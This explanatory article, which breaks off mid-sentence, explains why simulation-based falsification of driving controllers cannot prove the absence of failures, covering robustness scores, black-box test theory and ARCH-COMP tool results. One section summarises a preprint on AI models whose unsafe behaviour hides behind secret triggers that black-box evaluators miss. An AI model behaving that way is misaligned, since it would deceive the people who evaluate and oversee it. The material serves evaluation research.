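# Why simulation-based falsification cannot guarantee that a driving controller is free of failures

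## What is falsification, and what does it report when it finds nothing?

Falsification tests an automated machine by having a program search, in simulation, for a situation where the machine breaks one of its requirements. The program stops when it finds such a situation. Engineers use falsification on cars, aircraft and other systems in which software controls something physical.

Falsification is appealing because two older methods have limits. Formal verification proves mathematically that a system meets its requirements in every case, but it needs a mathematical description of the system and is often impractical for large ones. Road testing needs no such description, but serious accidents are rare. *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation* (O'Kelly, Sinha and colleagues, 2018) cites an estimate that automated cars would have to drive hundreds of millions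 of miles, and perhaps hundreds of billions, before their record could clearly demonstrate safety. A simulator can test the software as it is, faster than real time and without putting anyone at risk.

When a search ends in a simulated crash, engineers have a specific run in which the controller failed, and they can replay it. A search that finds no crash is much harder to interpret because it always leaves some scenarios untried.

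### What goes into a test

Adaptive cruise control is a good first example because a few numbers describe it almost completely. It holds a car at the driver's chosen speed and slows it down when there is a slower car in front. *Learning to falsify automated driving vehicles with prior knowledge* (Favrin, Nenchev and Cenedese, 2021) describes a search for failures of such a controller.

The *system under test* is the driving controller as implemented, together with the vehicle it controls. Favrin and colleagues want to test the actual code, if possible on the electronic unit that will run it in the car, so that timing faults also show up. A *scenario* is one complete simulated traffic situation, consisting of a starting state and the behaviour of everything around the vehicle from then on. For cruise control, a scenario is defined by the starting speed of the tested car (the host), its distance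 from the car in front, and how the front car speeds up and slows down. The simulation is deterministic, so the same numbers always give the same run.

The *parameter space* is the set of all scenarios that the search may try. Someone has to define it by choosing a list of numbers and a range for each. The cruise-control study covers motion along a single lane with a single car ahead, so no search of its parameter space will produce a motorcycle that cuts in between the two cars.

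The *specification* defines what the controller must do, in a form that a program can check on a simulated run. For cruise control, it uses the time headway, which is the distance to the front car divided by the host's speed. At 30 m/s, a gap of 60 m is a headway of two seconds. When the front car is far enough away that the gap divided by the desired headway is at least the driver's desired speed, the controller is in set-speed mode and must eventually hold that speed. When the front car is closer, the controller is in time-gap mode. It must eventually hold the desired headway and always keep the headway between a minimum and a maximum. In both modes, the host's acceleration must always stay within fixed limits.

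Engineers usually write such requirements in temporal logic, a formal language with exact counterparts for "eventually" and "at all times", and the two kinds of requirement are refuted differently. Corso, Moss and colleagues (2020) explain in *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* that a single concrete run can refute a requirement that some bad event never happens. Refuting a requirement that some good event eventually happens takes a formal argument, since the car might have reached the desired speed a second after the recording ended. In a test of fixed length, "eventually" in practice means "before the end", so a scenario too short for the car to reach the desired speed counts as a violation even though the controller worked correctly.

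Falsification tools compute a *robustness score* for each run, because a pass or fail alone would give the search little guidance. The score measures how far the run is from violating the specification, and it is negative when the run does violate it. *Large Language Models as Falsifiers for Cyber-Physical Systems* (Arjomandbigdeli, Zhou and Bak, 2026) gives an example in which a simulated car must not exceed a speed of 120 in the first 20 seconds. The score is 120 minus the car's top speed in that window. With full throttle early on and none afterwards, the car peaks at 119.6 inside the window and scores about +0.42. This run narrowly passes, even though the car exceeds 120 shortly after the window closes. With full throttle throughout, the car reaches 120.2 and scores −0.21, which makes the run a *counterexample*, a scenario in which the controller violates its specification.

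When a specification has several parts that must all hold throughout a run, its score is usually the lowest score of any part at any moment. This minimum compares quantities in different units, such as seconds of headway and metres per second squared of acceleration, and Corso and colleagues warn that whichever quantity has the larger numbers can dominate. Taking minima also makes the score non-smooth. The score of a complex system generally has many local minima, so a search that only ever moves to lower scores may end at one that is not the lowest.

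### The search loop and its empty result

*Falsification* is the search of the parameter space for a scenario with a negative robustness score. A search program proposes a scenario, the simulator runs it, and a monitor computes its score. If the score is negative, the search stops and returns the scenario as a counterexample. Otherwise, the program records the scenario and its score, uses all the results so far to choose the next scenario, and continues until it has used its allotted simulations.

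Tools differ mainly in how they choose the next scenario to simulate. Simulated annealing moves randomly through the parameter space, favouring lower scores but sometimes accepting a higher one to avoid getting stuck. Other tools fit a *surrogate model*, a fast learned approximation that predicts the score without running the simulator, and search it for low scores before running a real simulation. A *learned falsifier* is a model trained on simulation results to propose scenarios likely to make the controller fail. Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues use a general-purpose language model instead. They give it the names of the inputs, the requirement and the last ten results, and it proposes the next scenario.

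A search that finds nothing leaves a modest record. In ARCH-COMP, a competition in which research groups compare falsification tools, each tool gets ten runs per requirement, with up to 1,500 simulations in each run. The participants report how many of the ten runs found a counterexample and how many simulations the successful runs needed on average. If no run succeeded, the first entry is a 0 and the second is a dash. Uniform random search has this result for the speed limit of 120, even though a driver could break that limit by keeping the throttle pressed.

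Some researchers also note when a search has stopped making progress. *Privacy-Preserving Robust Monitoring of Dense-Time Temporal Logic* (2026) records the iteration at which the lowest score has gone 300 iterations without changing. It treats this as a hint that the search has reached a local minimum, a scenario that every small change makes safer, although some very different scenario may be worse. The stall is evidence about the search, since it can happen whether the controller is sound or dangerous.

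### Any failure, the likeliest failure, or the probability of failure

Falsification as described so far does not account for how often a scenario would occur on a road. Doing so requires a *base distribution*, a probability distribution over scenarios meant to reflect ordinary traffic, weather and road-user behaviour. O'Kelly and colleagues estimated theirs from public video of American highway traffic. They trained an ensemble of models to imitate the drivers in the video, then sampled from the ensemble so that the other cars would behave in a range of human ways.

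Given a base distribution, Corso and colleagues distinguish three tasks of safety validation. Falsification looks for any scenario x in which the controller fails. Most-likely-failure analysis looks for the failing scenario with the greatest probability p(x). Failure probability estimation measures how likely a scenario drawn from the base distribution is to end in failure.

Suppose, for example, that a controller fails in only two scenarios, one that occurs once in a million drives in ordinary traffic and one that occurs once in a thousand. Falsification is complete when it finds either one. Most-likely-failure analysis must find the once-in-a-thousand scenario. Probability estimation must return the sum of the two probabilities, 0.001001, and a method that missed the more common failure would give an estimate about a thousand times too low.

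The usual reason for not demanding a driving controller that never fails is that no such controller exists. O'Kelly and colleagues point out that other drivers can cause a crash whatever the automated car does, and that trying to exclude crashes where the car bears no blame leads to endless exceptions. They ask whether a car that runs a red light to escape an out-of-control truck from behind has driven "correctly". They avoid this question by measuring how often, in standard traffic, a safety quantity such as the time to collision drops below a threshold. *Scalable Autonomous Vehicle Safety Validation through Dynamic Programming and Scene Decomposition* (2020) concludes that if every car can be made to crash somehow, the search should focus on likely crashes, which traditional falsification is poorly suited to finding.

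Moss, Kochenderfer and colleagues (2023) observe in *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems* that estimating the probability of failure also accomplishes the other two tasks, since the method has to collect failures to build its estimate and can then pick out the most probable among them. This estimate requires a base distribution, which somebody must build and defend. Falsification needs none, which makes it easier to set up, but it doesn't show how probable the failures it finds are. When a falsification run finds no failures, the number of passes does not translate directly into a probability either, because the search chose its scenarios to provoke failure.

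Specialists have not fully settled how much a falsification run that finds no failures tells us about a system's safety. Corso and colleagues write in their survey that confidence in a system grows as more sampling turns up no failure, and that in practice a system is considered safe after "adequate" exploration. A Stanford AI Lab blog post about the survey says that one area still needing work is how sure one can be when no failure has appeared.

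### Attacking a cruise controller

Favrin and colleagues made their falsification search favour severe violations by giving it a reward of R = exp(−ρ), where ρ is the robustness score. A run that just meets the specification, with ρ = 0, gets a reward of 1. The near miss at +0.42 from the speed-limit example would get 0.66, and the counterexample at −0.21 would get 1.23. The exponential makes the reward rise more and more steeply as violations become more severe, but the best scenario stays the same because a lower score always means a higher reward. The survey by Corso and colleagues lists an earlier method, from 2018, that minimised −exp(−ρ).

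The search program is a reinforcement learning agent, a program that improves its choices by trial and reward. Before each run, it chooses the whole scenario at once: the host's initial speed, the initial gap, and the front car's acceleration over a series of stretches. After the simulator runs the scenario, the agent receives the reward and a summary of the run that includes the lowest headway and the extremes of speed and acceleration. It then retrains. The agent uses two neural networks, one to propose scenarios and the other to estimate the reward a proposal will bring.

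Left to itself, such an agent can collect rewards for scenarios that no controller could survive. Favrin and colleagues exclude these with a check on the starting state, which assumes the worst case, an emergency stop by the front car. A car travelling at speed v and braking at a constant rate a needs a distance of v²/2a to stop. Take both cars at 30 m/s. The host may brake at no more than 3.5 m/s², the limit that the paper takes from the international standard for adaptive cruise control, and needs 900/7 = 128.6 m. The front car can brake at 0.8 g, or 7.86 m/s², and needs only 57.3 m. The host therefore has to make up the difference out of the gap. If it starts less than about 71 m behind, a collision is unavoidable once the front car brakes fully, and the scenario is trivial. At 20 m/s the same calculation gives about 32 m. (The paper prints the labels of the front car's two limits the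 wrong way round, with −0.8 g as the maximum acceleration and 0.4 g as the minimum.)

When the agent proposes a scenario that fails the check, the program replaces it with the nearest one that passes. A similar rule can exclude scenarios too short for the host to reach its desired speed even at the highest comfortable acceleration.

The check covers only the start of the run. A gap of 71 m at 30 m/s is a headway of 2.4 seconds. A controller set to follow at two seconds would start at that safe distance and close to 60 m, where it would again be unable to avoid a crash if the car ahead made an emergency stop. So a run that passes the check can still end in a real failure, in which the controller brings the car into danger that a different controller would have avoided.

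The second piece of prior knowledge is a model-based falsifier. It replaces the simulator with simple equations of motion for the two cars, and the tested software with a formula for how a cruise controller behaves. An ordinary optimisation routine then looks for the scenario with the highest reward in this simplified model. The search is fast, but its accuracy depends on how closely the formula matches the tested software.

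The combined method runs both and uses the learning agent to find where the formula is wrong. The agent now receives the difference between the model's prediction and the simulator's result. Its reward is the actual reward plus any amount by which the actual reward exceeds the prediction. If the model predicts 1.2 and the simulator returns 1.5, the agent receives 1.8; if the simulator returns 1.0, it receives 1.0. To produce the scenario that runs, the method takes the model's previous proposal and shifts it by its differences from the agent's new proposal and the model's new proposal. It then applies the same check for trivial starts.

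### What the experiment found

Each test scenario lasted 30 seconds and divided the front car's behaviour into five stretches of constant acceleration. Simulating and scoring one scenario took 0.3 seconds on a laptop processor. Training took about 30 seconds per episode for the purely learning-based version and about 15 seconds for the combined one, so the 350 episodes of the main comparison come to just under three hours for the slower version.

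Over those episodes, the agent with the check on trivial scenarios reached higher rewards and progressed more steadily than the agent without it. The best scenario that Favrin and colleagues show from learning with prior knowledge ends in a collision at about 16 seconds. Given how the scenario started, suitable braking could have prevented the collision.

The two simpler searches, the learning agent without prior knowledge and the model-based falsifier on its own, also found a collision. In both cases, the front car brakes as hard as it can from the first moment. This too is a genuine failure from a safe start, but any test engineer would have tried it first, and it earned a lower reward. Both searches missed the worse scenario, although it was within their parameter space. The paper attributes this to the shape of the reward, whose many peaks make the highest one hard to find. *Failure Probability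 Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (2024) describes this as a general drawback of falsification, which tends to converge on a single failure, such as the most likely or the most severe, and leaves the rest unexplored.

It is unclear how far the result carries over to a production car. The paper's stated aim is to test actual implementations, but the experiment tested the Intelligent Driver Model, a textbook formula that traffic researchers published in 2000 to describe how drivers follow one another. The model-based falsifier used the same formula. The only difference between the model and the tested system was a friction term in the host's motion, so the combined method, which is designed to learn such differences, had very little to learn. Favrin and colleagues acknowledge this and report that the combined method progressed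 about as well as the agent that had only the check on trivial scenarios.

The friction term probably has a misprinted sign. As printed, it multiplies the host's speed by 1.01 at every step of a tenth of a second, which speeds the car up. At 30 m/s that adds 3 m/s² of acceleration, nearly enough to cancel the host's strongest braking. If the simulation ran that way, the check on starting states, which ignores friction, would have accepted starting states from which no controller could avoid failure. If the sign is only a misprint, friction helped the host to brake, and the check was stricter than it needed to be.

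The paper also claims that the method produces a critical situation that would otherwise take several thousand kilometres of real or randomised driving to encounter, but it gives no calculation for this figure.

The search still found failures of the controller, as it was meant to, so the caveat in the paper's closing paragraph concerns falsification in general. A method is *complete* if it finds a counterexample whenever one exists, so that finding none proves there is none. The paper notes that some model-based methods are complete with respect to their own model, but this guarantee does not automatically extend to the software in the car. No existing falsification approach can guarantee completeness for the actual implementation, so a failing scenario may exist even if the search finds none.

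Favrin and colleagues then suggest a remedy in a single sentence, which is the origin of the proposal. They write that one could address the problem by quantifying the quality of the learned model with respect to base distribution simulation models, which describe how other road users, the weather and other conditions normally behave. They leave this to future work and don't specify a measure of quality or how good a model would have to be.

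## Why does finding no failure not show that there is none?

When engineers call a controller safe within a parameter space, they claim that no scenario in it has a negative robustness score. One scenario with a negative score refutes the claim, but 1,500 passes confirm it only for the 1,500 scenarios tested.

In *Notes on Structured Programming*, the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra (1970) wrote that one can use testing to show "the presence of bugs, but never to show their absence". His reason was that even a simple program accepts too many different inputs for anyone to try them all.

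### Which requirements can tests settle?

Torabi Dashti and Basin (2020), in *A Theory of Black-Box Tests*, reach a stronger conclusion with a different argument. In a black-box test, the tester supplies inputs and sees outputs without looking at the code. Torabi Dashti and Basin divide requirements into prohibitions and obligations. A prohibition rules out some behaviour, such as a cruise controller letting the headway fall below a minimum. A system that meets a prohibition still meets it after losing some of its behaviours. An obligation demands some behaviour, and a system that meets one still meets it after gaining others. The paper's example of an obligation is that a magic 8-ball, a fortune-telling toy, must be able to answer "ask again later".

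They prove that black-box tests can refute only prohibitions and verify only obligations, except for trivial requirements that either every system or no system meets. Seeing the toy give the right answer once verifies its obligation. Seeing it give other answers a thousand times doesn't refute the obligation, because the right answer may come next. Most of what people mean by safety consists of prohibitions, which a single violation refutes but no number of tests without a violation can verify.

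The proof relies on the fact that a tester cannot distinguish the system from any other that could produce the same observations, including one that is also capable of every other behaviour. No observation can therefore show that the tester has seen everything the system can do. The result holds "even if an infinite number of tests were allowed", whereas Dijkstra's reason would no longer apply if someone could run every input.

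Even infinitely many tests are not enough, because a system may be non-deterministic and respond differently when it gets the same input again. If every scenario always produces the same run, as in the cruise-control study, one pass shows that the controller will always pass that scenario. Determinism also makes it possible to refute some obligations, because a deterministic controller that responds wrongly to an input once will always respond wrongly to it.

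Determinism is itself a prohibition, since it rules out two different outputs for the same input. Tests can refute it but cannot verify it, so the evidence for it has to come from elsewhere. Such evidence is easy to get for a short formula in a simulator with no random elements, but harder to get for a car's electronic control unit. Torabi Dashti and Basin point out that programs with several tasks running at once can behave differently depending on the scheduler, the component that decides which task runs next. A scenario that passed once on such a unit might therefore fail when repeated. Testers sometimes assume that a fixed number of repeats will reveal every possible response, but the tests do not establish that either.

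### Two controllers with the same test results

Passing a finite number of tests does not rule out a failure in an untested scenario, even if the controller is deterministic. The proof is called an adversary argument because it involves an imaginary opponent who designs the controller after seeing the tests.

Suppose a search has run a list of scenarios on controller A, and A has passed them all. Some starting gap, say 83.217 m, was not used in any of them. Controller B has the same code as A plus one rule that makes it accelerate at 3 m/s², regardless of the traffic, if the starting gap was 83.217 m. The specification allows at most 2 m/s².

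In every tested scenario the extra rule stays inactive, so B drives exactly as A does and gets the same scores. But B immediately violates its specification in any scenario that starts at 83.217 m. Since B fails despite having the same test results as A, those results cannot show that A is free of failures, though A may well be.

Engineers are unlikely to write such a rule, and this knowledge of how they write code is a good reason to trust A more than the argument suggests. The argument includes no estimate of how many real controllers resemble B. However, some ordinary defects work in a similar way, since a mistake in a rarely used branch of a program has no effect until an input reaches that branch.

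Learning from earlier scores does not help the search find B's flaw. When the same search is run on B, it starts with the same scenario as it did on A, because it has no results yet. B gets the same score as A, so the search chooses the same next scenario, and this repeats until the budget runs out, without any result that would send the search towards 83.217 m.

A search that makes random choices might find the flaw by luck, but the opponent can make this unlikely. Dividing the starting speeds and the starting gaps into a thousand narrow bands each gives a million combinations. The opponent can then choose from a million versions of B, each of which fails in only one combination, a different one for each version. A search with 1,500 runs can try at most 1,500 combinations, so its chance of trying a given combination, averaged over all million, is at most 0.15%. For at least one version of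 B, the search therefore has at least a 99.85% chance of missing the flaw.

Learning from earlier scores does help with many real controllers, whose scores fall gradually as scenarios become more dangerous. *Part-X* (Pedrielli, Chotaliya and colleagues, 2021) notes that such searches have found failures in benchmark problems with a fraction of the effort random sampling needs, and sometimes where random sampling found none. It attributes this speed to selective sampling. But a search that follows falling scores runs few simulations where the scores look safe, and the scores around B's flaw look as safe as A's.

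### What a guarantee of eventual convergence is worth

Some optimisation methods are proven to find the lowest score in the long run. Pedrielli and colleagues say that global methods have such guarantees but often need many evaluations to reach a good solution.

Uniform random search is the simplest case. If failing scenarios fill a fraction p of the parameter space, the probability that n random runs all miss them is (1 − p)ⁿ. The only guarantee is that, for any p above zero, this probability approaches zero as n grows. Bringing it down to 5% takes about 3 million runs if p is one in a million, and about 3 billion if p is one in a billion. The tester doesn't know p, so they can't use this guarantee to decide how many runs are enough.

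In *Global Optimization*, the mathematician Aimo Törn extends this point to any search for the lowest value of a function. The search must try at least one point in the region from which moving downhill leads to that value. Without some lower limit on the size of the region, the values collected so far are not enough to determine when to stop. Törn concludes that the problem is in general unsolvable, and that any stopping rule is a rule of thumb unless it uses extra information.

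Antanas Žilinskas, a specialist in optimisation, explains that for a broad class of functions a method converges to the minimum if its trial points are dense, meaning that they eventually come arbitrarily close to every point in the space. A finite list of scenarios cannot meet this condition.

Torabi Dashti and Basin describe a procedure with the same limitation. For requirements that a computer can check from finite observations, it works through the possible observations in an order that eventually reaches each one. The procedure is certain to reveal a violation in finite time if there is one, but it never stops if the system meets the requirement. While it is still running, the tester therefore cannot tell whether the system meets the requirement or the procedure has yet to reveal a violation.

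### Bounds for systems with a hidden trigger

Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, puts numbers on a version of the adversary argument. The preprint concerns AI models whose unsafe behaviour depends on a hidden context. On most inputs an unsafe model gives the same outputs as a safe one. On a set of trigger inputs it does not. These inputs make up at most a fraction ε of the evaluation data and at least a fraction δ of what the model meets in use. The evaluator wants to estimate the model's average loss in use, on a scale from 0 to 1. The average loss on trigger inputs differs from the loss on other inputs by an amount G. (The preprint writes L for this, which is not the smoothness constant L used below.)

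One of the preprint's examples is a self-driving car tested on data with little snow and then sold to someone who lives where it snows all the time. Suppose that one test scenario in 10,000 has snow, that the owner drives only in snow, and that the car always fails in snow and never otherwise. Then ε = 0.0001, δ = 1 and G = 1. An evaluator who draws 1,500 scenarios at random has an 86% chance of drawing none with snow. If that happens, this car gets the same results as one that handles snow perfectly, although this car's true risk is 1 and the other's is 0. Any risk estimate the evaluator makes will then be off by at least 0.5 for one of the two cars.

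Srivastava proves that with m random draws, the expected error for at least one of the two models is at least (δG/4)(1 − ε)ᵐ. In the snow example, this bound is 0.215. The simple argument in the previous paragraph gives about 0.43, so the published constant is conservative.

When the evaluator chooses each input after seeing earlier outputs, the preprint assigns triggers to inputs at random, so every new input has the same chance ε of being a trigger, however the evaluator picks it. The chance of hitting a trigger in m choices is then at most mε, or 15% in the example. The reasoning is the same as for the million versions of B. The resulting lower limit on the expected error is (εG/4)(1 − mε), which is about 0.00002 in the example, roughly ten thousand times smaller than before. The limit is so low because randomly scattered triggers are, on average, as rare in use as in testing, so the flaw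 that the evaluator will probably miss also adds little to the average risk.

Srivastava uses cryptography to hide a trigger from an adaptive evaluator even though the trigger appears all the time once the system is in use. Whoever supplies the inputs in use has a secret key for constructing triggers, and the evaluator has no practical way to construct them without it. An attacker who had planted a fault in a car's software might have such a key, but nobody uses one to produce ordinary traffic.

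How much of this applies to a driving controller depends on the kind of test. The bound for random draws applies quite directly to Monte Carlo testing, which runs scenarios drawn at random from a base distribution, when the roads where the car is used differ from that distribution. Engineers who have thought of snow can test more of it, so the main danger is conditions that nobody thought to vary. The adaptive bound is closer to falsification, but it assumes that the triggers follow no pattern and that the outputs don't reveal when a trigger is nearby. Srivastava states that the bounds concern worst-case models and don't imply that typical trained models behave this way. A cruise controller described by a short formula is unlikely to do so, while a large neural network that processes camera images is harder to rule out. The preprint is also rough in places, and its proof of a separate result,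 on inspecting a model's internals, breaks off to correct the theorem it is proving. The bound for random draws uses a standard method and is easy to check by hand.

### The extra assumption that would close the gap

Tests can miss controller B's flaw because the controller's score drops suddenly between nearly identical scenarios. If sudden drops were impossible, a finite set of tests could be enough to rule out failures.

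Suppose that the score is Lipschitz continuous, meaning that it never changes by more than some constant L per unit of distance between two scenarios. Suppose also that every scenario in the parameter space lies within a distance r of some tested scenario, and that every tested score is greater than L·r. An untested scenario can then score at most L·r lower than its nearest tested neighbour. Since that neighbour scored more than L·r, the untested scenario must score above zero. Under these assumptions, the tests prove that there is no failure anywhere in the space.

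For example, suppose engineers vary only the starting gap, test it every 2 m, and know that the score changes by at most 0.05 per metre. Every gap is then within 1 m of a tested one, so the engineers can prove there is no failure if every tested score is above 0.05. If one test scores 0.03, they have to test more finely around it, so that every gap there is less than 0.6 m from a tested one.

As the scores approach zero, the tests have to be ever closer together, and at zero the method fails. The cruise-control study has this problem because its check on starting states admits scenarios in which only the hardest permitted braking, 3.5 m/s², avoids a collision. A controller that brakes that hard has no margin left before the acceleration limit and scores zero at best, and one that brakes less hard crashes. Every controller therefore scores zero or less in at least one scenario in the parameter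 space. The nearest tested scenario can then score at most L·r, so the condition for the proof is never met. To use the method, engineers would have to admit only starts that leave some braking in reserve. If they required that a car could survive by braking at 3 m/s², the smallest gap at 30 m/s would rise from about 71 m to about 93 m.

A greater difficulty is that nobody knows L, and tests provide only a lower limit on it. If two scenarios one unit apart have scores that differ by 0.4, L is at least 0.4, but it could be far larger if scores change faster between scenarios that nobody ran. Controllers A and B have the same scores on every test, so any estimate of L from those scores is the same for both and is wrong for B. An upper limit has to come from a formal proof based on the equations or the code.

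Many controllers have no finite L because they switch between modes. For example, a cruise controller might have an emergency mode that applies the full 3.5 m/s² once the headway drops below one second. In one scenario, the front car slows down and speeds up again, the headway falls to a minimum of 1.001 seconds, and the controller never brakes harder than 1 m/s². In another, the starting gap is 4 cm shorter, the headway reaches 0.999 seconds, and the emergency mode takes over. The margin to the braking limit falls from 2.5 m/s² to zero. For that part of the score, L would have to be more than 60 per metre, or more than 600 if a difference of 4 mm were enough to trigger the switch. The drop stays the same size however close together the two scenarios are, so no value of L is large enough.

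Pedrielli and colleagues treat the robustness score as a function with jumps of this kind. They assume continuity only locally, and their method divides the parameter space into regions and fits a separate statistical model in each. The method estimates a probability, which a later section discusses.

### What a grid would cost

Smoothness would also be of little practical use if covering the parameter space took too many runs. A scenario in the cruise-control study by Favrin and colleagues has eleven free numbers: two starting values, five accelerations of the front car, and the durations of four of those accelerations. The fifth duration follows from the other four because all five must add up to 30 seconds.

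With two values for each of the eleven numbers, there are 2¹¹ = 2,048 scenarios, which take about ten minutes to simulate at 0.3 seconds each. With ten values there are 10¹¹ scenarios, which would take one processor about 950 years and a thousand processors just under a year. Doubling the number of values to twenty multiplies the work by 2,048, so the thousand processors would need nearly two thousand years. The 1,500 simulations that the ARCH-COMP competition allows per run would cover one point in 67 million on the ten-value grid. These counts treat every combination as valid, which is correct if each length is expressed as a share of the time still left.

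Ten values per number is still coarse. If every range is scaled to a length of 1 and the values are at the centres of ten equal intervals, a scenario can differ from the nearest grid point by 0.05 in each of the eleven numbers, a distance of 0.05 × √11, or about 0.17. If going from one end of a range to the other can change the score by 3, then L is at least 3, and every one of the 10¹¹ scores would have to be above 0.5 to rule out failures between grid points. Without a known L, the completed grid would prove only that the 10¹¹ scenarios on it are safe. Controller B passes such a grid if none of the ten starting gaps is 83.217 m.

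### Where testing is complete

Dijkstra's remark has exceptions, and the essay *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence* points out that he discussed some of them in the same work. If a function accepts only a finite set of inputs, testing it on all of them can prove it correct. If it accepts infinitely many, tests can still show that it works for the inputs they cover. For example, a programmer can establish that a date function works for every day within 10,000 years of today by testing about 7.3 million dates, which a computer can do quickly.

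The same is possible for a driving controller when the list of scenarios is short and the simulation is deterministic. Suppose engineers fix 20 starting speeds, 20 starting gaps and 50 recorded manoeuvres of the front car. Simulating all 20,000 combinations takes an hour and forty minutes, and if they all pass, no failure exists among them. A finite set of scenarios can still be too large to test in full, though. The cruise-control space is finite because a computer stores every number with limited precision, but with 16 bits for each of the eleven numbers, it has about 10⁵³ scenarios.

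Testers can shorten such a list if they know that the controller treats a whole class of scenarios alike, because one test is then enough for the class. Torabi Dashti and Basin list this among the assumptions that let a limited number of tests stand for a large part of the input domain, or even all of it. Testers have to establish this assumption, like determinism and the value of L, by some means other than the tests. If the controller has a few clearly separated branches, they could do that by reading the code.

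## How often do search tools miss failures that are known to exist?

Controller B, which fails only when the starting gap is 83.217 m, is a made-up example. It proves that a search can miss a failure, but not that real tools often miss failures on ordinary models. To count misses, someone has to know that a failure exists, and for most models the only way to know is to find it with another search.

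In the falsification category of the ARCH-COMP competition, several research groups run their tools on the same models and requirements, so we can count the known failures that each tool misses. *ARCH-COMP 2026 Category Report* (Khandait, Arcaini and colleagues, 2026) gives results for eight tools and for uniform random search, which ignores the robustness scores.

### How the competition works

The models include a car with an automatic gearbox, a line of five cars, a fuel controller and a steam condenser. A tool looks for inputs, such as throttle and brake over time, that make the model violate a requirement. The rules define two kinds of input. With free inputs, each team decides how to build the signals, which may jump but must stay within set ranges. With constrained inputs, all teams use the same format. In the gearbox model, for example, this format lets throttle and brake jump at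 most once every five seconds.

Each requirement is tested in ten runs of up to 1,500 simulations because most searches make random choices. When a team reports a counterexample, the organisers use a separate program to check that the inputs stay in range and that the resulting simulation violates the requirement. Nobody can make a similar check on a search run that found nothing.

The tools were tested under less uniform conditions than the common rules suggest. ATheNA's team studied each model and wrote a hint for each requirement. CRLFal stopped after 100 simulations. ConBO-LS, the main method in Ψ-TaLiRo, shared its 1,500 simulations among all the requirements for a model, and its results date from 2025. CRLFal and FlexiFal ran only with constrained inputs, and their teams copied the results into the table for free inputs, so those entries are not evidence of how the tools perform with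 free inputs.

### A speed limit that most searches could not break

Requirement AT1 limits speed to 120 during the first 20 seconds. With constrained inputs, uniform random search, ARIsTEO and ATheNA found no violation in ten runs each, although each had up to 15,000 simulations in total. ConBO-LS found one in five of its ten runs, and ForeSee in eight. CRLFal succeeded in all ten, with about 31 simulations on average. GLLMPro, which uses a language model to generate candidate inputs, also succeeded in all ten, each time on the first simulation. Altogether, 37 of the 70 runs missed a failure that exists.

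The failing inputs are easy to describe but occupy very little of the parameter space. In the speed-limit example from Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues, full throttle throughout takes the car only to 120.2. The constrained format has four throttle settings and four brake settings in the first 20 seconds, and nearly all of them must be close to their best values to break the limit. If each of the eight had to fall in the most favourable tenth of its range, one random scenario in 100 million would break the limit, and 15,000 random scenarios would have a 0.015% chance of including one.

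ATheNA's hint for AT1, to keep the throttle high and the brake low, was correct. The search gave this hint more weight than the robustness score but still found no failure in any run, because the hint only roughly located a very small set of failing inputs.

GLLMPro had a different advantage. Its prompts keep the original signal names, so its language model, GPT-5, could guess from "throttle" and "brake" how to make a car go fast. GPT-5 may also have seen the benchmark in its training data, because reports on the competition have been online since 2017. Renaming the signals would help separate these explanations.

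Requirement CC4 concerns two adjacent cars in the line of five. At every moment in the first 65 seconds, a five-second stretch in which they stay at least 8 apart must begin within the next 30 seconds. To violate it, a search must find a 35-second period in which the cars never keep that gap for five seconds straight. With constrained inputs, 42 of the 60 recorded runs missed the failure.

The table shows how many of ten runs succeeded with constrained inputs. AT6b limits the speed to 50 in the first eight seconds if the engine stays below 3,000 rpm. CC5 is another requirement on the gaps between the five cars.

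| Search | AT1 | AT6b | CC4 | CC5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform random | 0 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| ARIsTEO | 0 | 4 | 0 | 10 |
| ATheNA | 0 | 9 | 1 | 10 |
| CRLFal | 10 | 10 | 8 | 10 |
| FlexiFal | no result | 10 | no result | 10 |
| ForeSee | 8 | 10 | 8 | 10 |
| GLLMPro | 10 | 9 | no result | 7 |
| Ψ-TaLiRo (ConBO-LS) | 5 | 6 | 1 | 10 |

A tool that succeeds on a hard requirement can still fail on an easy one. GLLMPro found a violation of the speed limit on its first attempt but missed the CC5 failure in three runs, while random search found the CC5 failure every time, with about 37 simulations on average. CRLFal has the best record here, though it has no results for the fuel controller or the steam condenser. On some requirements, no tool missed the failure. For example, every tool with a result for CC1, a simple limit on the gap between two cars, succeeded in all ten runs.

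### The same failure under a different input description

Under requirement AT51, a gearbox that shifts into first gear must stay there for at least 2.5 seconds. Search tools were tested on this requirement with free and with constrained inputs, using the same gearbox model. With free inputs, uniform random search found a violation in one run out of ten, after 923 simulations. With constrained inputs, it found one in all ten runs, after about 20 simulations on average. ARIsTEO and ConBO-LS had no successes with free inputs and ten with constrained inputs.

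The rules for free inputs allow every signal that the constrained format allows, so the violations also exist with free inputs. But a team may search only some of the allowed signals. The Ψ-TaLiRo team joined its throttle and brake settings with a smooth curve for free inputs and used abrupt steps for constrained inputs. Smooth curves seldom contain the sudden changes that would make a gearbox shift twice in quick succession. This probably explains the difference, although Khandait and colleagues don't give a cause.

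A search can therefore find no failures because the chosen input format excluded most of the failing scenarios. Running more simulations in the same format would help little or not at all.

### Why searches miss

A search that learns from its results concentrates on whatever has worked so far. The cross-entropy method, for example, draws a batch of scenarios, fits a new distribution to the most promising ones, and draws the next batch from that distribution. After a few rounds, most of its simulations resemble the promising scenarios it found early. Chang, Vargas and colleagues (2026) warn in *Reinforcement Learning for Falsification of Dynamic Driving Scenarios* that such methods can settle in a local minimum when there are many inputs to vary.

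The automatic score for AT51 depends only on the gear, and the gearbox has four gears, so the score can take only a few values. Small changes to the throttle usually leave it unchanged, and the search then cannot tell whether a change helped. The ATheNA team gave this score a weight of zero, so the search relied entirely on the team's own hint. The team did the same for the matching requirement on fourth gear, where the hint failed in all ten runs with free inputs.

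Searches that fit a surrogate model usually assume that similar scenarios get similar scores. Elimelech, Lahijanian and colleagues note in *Falsification of Autonomous Systems in Rich Environments* that users of Bayesian optimisation, a common method of this type, often choose such assumptions to simplify the computation rather than because they know them to be true. They add that performance can drop sharply when a specification has several parts. GLLMPro doesn't fit a surrogate, but its results may show a similar drop. It needed about 31 simulations on average to violate AT6a, and about 351 to violate a requirement that combines AT6a with two others. Every violation of AT6a also violates the combined requirement, so the second task should have been no harder.

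AT6b shows how a quantity with large numbers can mask another in the score. A run violates AT6b only if the engine stays below 3,000 rpm and the car still reaches 50 in the first eight seconds. The standard score is the larger of two numbers:
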